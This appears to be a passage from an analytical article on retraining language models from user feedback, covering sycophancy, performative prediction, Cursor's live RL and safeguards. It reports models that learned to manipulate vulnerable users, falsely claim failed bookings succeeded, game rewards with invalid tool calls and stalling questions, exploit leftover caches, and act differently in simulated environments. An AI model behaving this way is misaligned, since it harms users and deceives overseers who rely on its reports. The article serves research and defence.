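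OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems, including those involving personality and deception, block a launch. Testers' concerns could now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. The company also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to introduce an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

### Training signals from the next message

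Few users rate messages with a thumbs up or down, so a developer may prefer to reward whatever keeps people talking. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using about 3.1 million chatbot messages from the BlenderBot 3 deployment. They trained classifiers to predict how a user would respond to a message, such as whether the user would reply at all or write at least 20 words. A smaller BlenderBot model then generated 20 candidate replies, and a classifier selected the one most likely to get the desired response.

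Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the model's ordinary ones. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost. GPT-3.5 labelled the controversial and unfriendly replies, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90 percent of the time.

| Response the classifier sought | Lead over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
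|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive tone and at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joy and at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Optimizing for any reply produced the highest share of controversial messages, possibly because they provoked people into answering again. Optimizing for joyful replies of some length halved that share, from 17 to 8.5 percent. Both signals came from the same conversations, so the harm depended on which user behaviour the researchers chose to reward.

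Crowdworkers liked the results of the signal for long replies best overall, even though the share that were unfriendly rose from 9 to 12.5 percent. With about 200 replies behind each percentage, that rise amounts to only seven replies and could be chance. Still, an average preference can improve while a particular fault gets worse.

A reply can also bring users joy without benefiting them. Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious conversations about injustice or a bad day. Their method was fairly mild because it could only choose among replies the model had already written, whereas retraining can make a rare kind of reply common.

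### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, retrained models repeatedly to win approval. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. The main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which already had safety training and mostly behaved well at the start. The researchers built four environments in which approval and benefit would conflict:

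- **Therapy:** a user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approves of encouragement.
- **Booking:** the booking tool fails, but the user can't see this and reacts badly when told.
- **Advice:** a user is unsure about trying something harmful, and gives better ratings later if they try it and enjoy it.
- **Politics:** a user reveals an opinion and approves of agreement.

In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers selected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used KTO to train the model toward the well-rated conversations and away from the badly rated ones, then began the next round with the updated model. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views.

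Real users are unlikely to all reward a model for encouraging self-destructive behaviour, so the researchers changed the therapy environment. In the new version, only 2 percent of users rewarded such encouragement, and the rest approved of sound advice. The model learned to identify the vulnerable minority from clues in their background descriptions and encourage their self-destructive behaviour, while giving everyone else sound advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't reveal that these users were gullible.

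A small minority can have this effect because the model can treat users differently. Suppose 2 percent of users are vulnerable and rate encouragement 0.9 and good advice 0.3, while everyone else rates encouragement 0.1 and good advice 0.8. Giving everyone good advice averages 0.790, and giving everyone encouragement averages 0.116. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving everyone else good advice averages 0.802, so a developer tracking average approval would see a slight improvement.

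One of the two safeguards the researchers tried was mixing examples from public safety datasets into the training data. This did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made a harmful model look safer. The tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour anyway, since scores often didn't change after training, including when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable.

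The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. It often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every environment. In the therapy and politics environments, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model still learned it from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking environment, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model then learned a tactic that is harder to notice, talking users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

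The experiment is good evidence about what training does when some users reward harmful answers. It doesn't show how many real users behave that way, since the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable and admit that the advice environment was unrealistic. They argue that even a very small minority of such users would be enough to cause the problem. They thought a trial with real people would be too expensive and ethically difficult.

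Products with a memory give a model more of the clues it needs for this targeting. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were invented, but the effect appeared without any further training.

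### Whether annotators do better

Annotators may like agreement as much as users do, in which case paying for their judgments may not solve the problem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed existing data on human preferences and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They also found that both people and reward models sometimes ranked a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

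Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the two groups more directly. They had a language model grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Their data came from visitors to the voting site Chatbot Arena, the annotators of Community Alignment, and Anthropic's crowdworkers, who judged replies as if they had written the requests. The gap is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

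| Who judged | More agreeable reply preferred | Less agreeable reply preferred | Gap | Gap when the user's moral claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment annotators | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, users and crowdworkers each preferred the more agreeable reply about 59 percent of the time, excluding ties, compared with 52 percent for Community Alignment's annotators. Some of this preference was justified, because the user was often right.

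The groups differed much more on invalid moral claims, where Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly favoured agreement. As the user's claim became more consequential, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among these visitors but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among Anthropic's crowdworkers. This would make sense if people find it harder to accept correction about their own lives than to approve of it for someone else. But the datasets also contain different questions and replies from different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who judged.

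Preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Their three tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and protected users' feelings when giving advice. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

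A developer who replaces users with annotators would therefore keep any sycophancy the model had learned from its example answers. However, the study doesn't test the change OpenAI described, which was adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product to an existing mix of rewards.

Williams and colleagues point out an advantage of paid annotation. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person. This protection is weaker when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's did.

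Developers can also instruct annotators to penalise agreement with false claims, which they can hardly ask of the public. But instructions can also make the problem worse. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed a value such as empathy. The instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that validated the user's views. After training, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 6.0 points higher with the judge that emphasised supportiveness than with the one that suppressed it. The average difference was 3.0 points across 20 values that the researchers had chosen as likely to have this effect. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

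Time and expertise help most when an answer can be checked. An annotator with an hour can look up a medical claim, and a tax adviser can spot a wrong deduction that would please a client. Annotators who lack time and expertise are easy to mislead too. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which training on annotators' feedback led models to win approval for wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

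Expertise is less useful for personal advice, because a specialist can't know whether a particular user will regret sending a message. The developer could ask the user again a week later, which would reveal some of the regret but miss harm the user doesn't recognize. Sharma, McCain and colleagues describe about 50 further cases in which Claude had confirmed users' conspiracy theories or other false beliefs. Some of these people ended relationships or lost money as a result, and most still believed what Claude had told them.

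## Repeated retraining on a model's own users

Even one round of training on users' approval can reward the wrong answers. Repeated rounds add another problem, because people's reactions to each version of the model train the next, and meanwhile people change how they use the product. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites studies in which people reworded their prompts to suit a model and used it less after seeing it make mistakes. If complaints fall over several rounds, the answers may have improved, or people may have stopped asking the questions that the model gets wrong.

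One advantage of retraining on fresh data, though, is that the data is on-policy. It comes from the version of the model being trained, so it contains the mistakes that version still makes. But to get on-policy reactions from users, a developer has to release every new version to the public, usually after only brief testing.

### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this cycle mathematically. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

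Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce when that model is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data comes from one fixed source. In repeated retraining, the source depends on the previous model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

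ε < γ / β

The three quantities come from three assumptions:

- **Sensitivity (ε):** if the parameters move by some distance, the data moves by at most ε times that distance.
- **Strong convexity (γ):** the loss is shaped like a bowl with a curvature of at least γ, so any given data has one clearly best model.
- **Joint smoothness (β):** the slope of the loss changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data.

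People's response to changes in the model must be weak relative to how firmly the data determines the best model. If any one of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

Suppose a chatbot has one parameter, the length of its answers, and people want 100 words plus half the length they are used to. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1, and here it is 0.5. If the chatbot starts at 100 words, later versions write 150, 175 and 187.5 words, and the length approaches 200. If people instead wanted 100 words plus 1.2 times the length they are used to, the answers would grow to 220, 364 and 537 words and keep growing.

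A stable model is one that further retraining would leave unchanged, but it isn't necessarily a good one. The chatbot's 200-word answers are the length people want partly because the chatbot has accustomed them to that length. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss, when each model's loss is measured on the data that model produces.

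The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex. The theory also assumes that the same model always receives the same data, but people who have used a chatbot for a year behave differently from newcomers. A developer therefore can't calculate ε to prove that a product is safe to retrain. The theorem is more useful for identifying how strongly users respond to the model as the quantity to worry about.

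Strong influence isn't always fatal. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the outcome also depends partly on something the model can't influence, such as the quality of a video. He calls this part the stable signal. In his simplest setting, the training includes a penalty of strength δ on large predictions. If s is the stable signal for an item and b is how much a higher prediction raises the later outcome, then the prediction settles at

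s / (1 + δ − b)

provided that b is smaller in size than 1 + δ. Suppose a model predicts users' approval of two answers. A correction has s = 1 and b = 0.2, while flattery has s = 0.6 and b = 0.8 because people come to expect it. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1.25 for the correction and 3.0 for flattery. With δ = 1, they settle at about 0.56 and 0.50, so the correction comes out ahead. The penalty helps only because the stable signal favoured the correction in the first place. If people's uninfluenced taste were for flattery, retraining would preserve that taste.

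Another way to limit the model's influence is to keep adding data that doesn't come from it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a model that trains on the outputs its users choose, while the users' preferences drift towards what the model produces. With no other data, a type of output that starts with a large enough lead eventually replaces all the others, and users come to prefer it. With enough fixed reference data mixed in, the process reaches the same outcome wherever it starts. For a chatbot, annotators' conversations could serve as the fixed data, although the outcome would then also reflect annotators' habits. Wei and colleagues tested their theory on image generators and GPT-2, an early language model.

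### Cursor Tab

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes in unusual detail how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on live user feedback. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of accepted and rejected suggestions to learn from.

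In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion is therefore worthwhile only when p is above 25 percent. The model learns both what to suggest and when to show nothing, so it doesn't need a separate filter for poor suggestions.

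Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which makes actions with high rewards more likely. The method is valid only for suggestions that came from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to get the data for the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, and the benefit is fewer interruptions. If programmers had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of every 79 and reject 54 instead of 75.

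### Cursor Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. In March 2026, Cursor announced that it could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and updates the model's parameters. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

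Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work, so live training covers what simulation leaves out. Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, had already been through extensive reinforcement learning (Cursor, *Introducing Composer 1.5*, 2026), so any gain from live training came on top of that.

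Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13 percent less often, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3 percent. It doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error. If these changes are relative, a 10 percent rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would have fallen to about 9.7 percent. Cursor doesn't list its reward signals in full, but if they included persisting edits and dissatisfied messages, the tests partly measured what the model had been trained to do.

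### Two reward hacks

Composer learned to exploit two flaws in how Cursor calculated rewards. One was that Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, which is a formatted request by the agent to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. A valid attempt with a 30 percent chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, whereas a discarded attempt effectively scores 0. Tab also scores 0 when it shows nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to hold back. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

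The other flaw was that part of the reward depended on the code Composer wrote, so the model could avoid a penalty by writing none. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

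Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to do successfully, because a hack that would pass a benchmark is less likely to satisfy real users who are trying to get things done. In their view, every attempted hack becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true, but reward hacking occurs when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

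The clarifying questions are weak evidence that users expose cheating. A programmer who received one would probably have thought the assistant was being cautious, and the reward didn't penalise the delay. Cursor's staff found the problem by watching the rate of edits across many conversations. The post doesn't explain how they discovered the broken tool calls.

Monitoring can also expose hacks in training that doesn't involve real users. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*, an article on DevOps.com, reports that a later version found shortcuts in its simulated training tasks. In one case, which Cursor caught with monitoring tools, it recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how staff noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and added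 rewards to correct such habits.

Real use does remove one opportunity for cheating. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks there. Programmers also run the code they get, so they discover many failures that a chatbot's users would miss. The claim that users expose cheating is therefore most plausible for faults that users can see and the developer chooses to record.

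### A year of nightly training

Engineers closely watch the product that Cursor's posts describe. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied small models that retrain every night without such supervision. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough for a personal device. Kongsilp ran 127 simulations, each covering up to a year.

Every day, the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts to use for training. At night, the model trained on those attempts and a sample of other recently chosen ones. Training changed only a small set of added parameters. Most simulations used WebShop, an artificial online shop where the model has to find and buy a suitable product. Kongsilp regularly tested each model on 50 reserved tasks, with scores from 0 to 100.

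The main comparison was between judges. One used the shop's true score, which a deployed system wouldn't have. Another received the user's verdict directly, with no words to interpret. In two others, the shopping model reviewed its own work, once with the user's comment and once without. The last was a separate model that read the user's request and reaction but not the result. Kongsilp built three versions of this reaction reader and froze each one so that the shopping model's training couldn't change it. The "plain" users in the table either responded to each outcome with a fixed kind of sentence or stayed silent. The "realistic" users could also be vague, settle for a poor result, or give up politely.

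| Judge | Simulated users | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Both kinds | 62 to 63 |
| User's verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 |
| Model's own review | Plain | 27.0 |
| Model's own review, with the user's comment | Both kinds | 15 to 23 |
| Reaction reader, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 |
| Reaction reader, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Reaction reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 |
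| No training | Plain | 14.2 |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then declined. Without the user's comment, they averaged 55 on day 7 but 27 a week later. In the year-long simulations, models that also had the comment peaked at 52 on about day 6 and ended the year at 5. A model whose work was judged by the true outcome scored 61 at the end of the year, so nightly training did not always lead to decline.

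The skill was simple. Before training, the model completed a purchase in only 19 percent of the test tasks, mostly because it ran out of steps. After training on feedback based on the true outcome, it completed a purchase in 99 percent, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A model counted as collapsed when it had almost stopped buying anything. Kongsilp warns that the results may not carry over to subtler skills.

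### Polite reactions to failure

Version 2 of the reaction reader failed when users were polite. In one case, the model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave the attempt the top score, so the model trained on a failure. In three of the five runs with this reader, the model trained on one to three such attempts on the first night. Scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57.

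For version 3, Kongsilp added a first step that checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. If it wasn't, the model learned nothing from it. On the same recorded reactions, version 3 mistook 1.0 percent of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8 percent for version 2. But it also recognised fewer real acceptances, 59 percent instead of 70. The comparison favours version 3, because Kongsilp built it after seeing version 2 fail and included an almost identical give-up in its labelling guide.

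Four of the five runs with version 3 scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the runs that used the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10 percent of their lessons were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined and suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test whether having too few lessons is the cause.

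Across 97 runs of 14 days each, the rank correlation between the share of failed attempts among the lessons and the final score was −0.81, where −1 would mean that runs with a smaller share of failures always scored higher. Kongsilp acknowledges that this correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces little except failures. Without the runs that used the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61.

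The first night is better evidence because every run began at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a reaction reader learned from a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven ended between 0 and 3, while none of the other 13 collapsed.

A simple calculation shows why early mistakes can reinforce themselves. Suppose a judge accepts 40 percent of successful attempts and 3 percent of failed ones. If the model succeeds 15 percent of the time, failures make up

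0.85 × 0.03 / (0.85 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.40) ≈ 30 percent

of its lessons. If training raises its success rate to 90 percent, the figure falls below 1 percent. But if a bad night lowers its success rate to 5 percent, failures make up 59 percent of the next lessons, even though the judge is exactly as accurate as before.

### Failures the user cannot see

WebShop's simulated users knew whether the purchase was right. To remove this advantage, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Another company's language model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customers. They often sincerely thanked the agent for work it had not done. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and then told it that everything was perfect, though the agent had not completed the task.

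Version 3 read these reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the lessons it accepted came from failures that customers had thanked the agent for. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 percent. Filtering out unreliable users would not have prevented this, because the customers were honest.

A judge that knew the true outcome did not fully solve the problem either, as the larger model's overall success rate still fell from 23 to 13 percent. About three-quarters of its training examples came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its score rose from 28 to 35 percent on airline tasks but fell from 32 to 10 percent on phone support, which it never practised. Learning only from successes may narrow a model towards what it already does well, but the evidence is weak because there were only three runs and the tests were small.

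Kongsilp's study is a single-author preprint that used only simulated users and models far smaller than those behind commercial assistants. Most comparisons rest on three to five runs per judge. With every judge except the true outcome, the shopping model also got a second attempt after a failure and extra training on the corrected pairs, so the judge may not explain all of the differences. The study is more convincing as a demonstration of how unsupervised retraining can fail than as an estimate of how often it would.

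### Safeguards for repeated retraining

Testing each version before release is the most common safeguard, but it can miss a gradual decline when releases are frequent. At one version every five hours, a company could release about 33 in a week. If each lost 0.3 points on a test, no single drop would look significant, yet the total loss would be about 10 points. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would reveal the decline. Tests can also leave out work that customers do. Cursor's main benchmark, CursorBench, may have this problem because its tasks come from the company's own engineers' coding sessions, though they are more realistic than those in most public tests.

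Comparing results on different sets of prompts can reveal overfitting. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chatbot. For version 12, the reward model preferred the new answers to the old ones 70.7 percent of the time on prompts from user traffic, but only 43.7 percent of the time on prompts from internal conversations. In a seven-day test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent. The developers now treat a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning, and aim to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65 percent.

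Rollback limits the damage when testing misses a fault, as when OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o. When a model is continuously retrained, restoring the old version isn't enough, because the faulty version's conversations may still be in the training data. Kongsilp's collapsed run with version 3 stayed at 0 for 60 days while it kept retraining on its bad lessons. A developer therefore needs to record which version produced each example and remove those from the faulty version. Even then, rollback can't undo changes in users' expectations.

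Abstaining on unclear reactions works earlier, by keeping doubtful examples out of training. It reduced errors in Kongsilp's simulations but left the model with little to learn from, and it can't detect when a user clearly and sincerely thanks the model for a wrong answer. Freezing the judge prevents the model's training from making the judge more lenient. But the model can still learn to exploit a frozen judge's errors, and the judge may become outdated as users and answers change. Meta instead retrains its reward models on fresh data in each cycle. A developer could do the same while keeping an older judge for comparison, and investigate if the two increasingly disagree.

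Of these safeguards, only delayed outcome checks add information the user did not have at the time. Kongsilp suggests looking for consequences such as a returned product or a cancelled booking. In Hardt's terms, such outcomes are useful if they contain a signal that the model can't influence. But they conflict with rapid retraining. At Cursor's fastest pace, a result that takes a week to appear would arrive about 33 versions late and would no longer be on-policy. Developers can still use late results to check whether the quick rewards favoured the right answers, and slow down releases if they did not.
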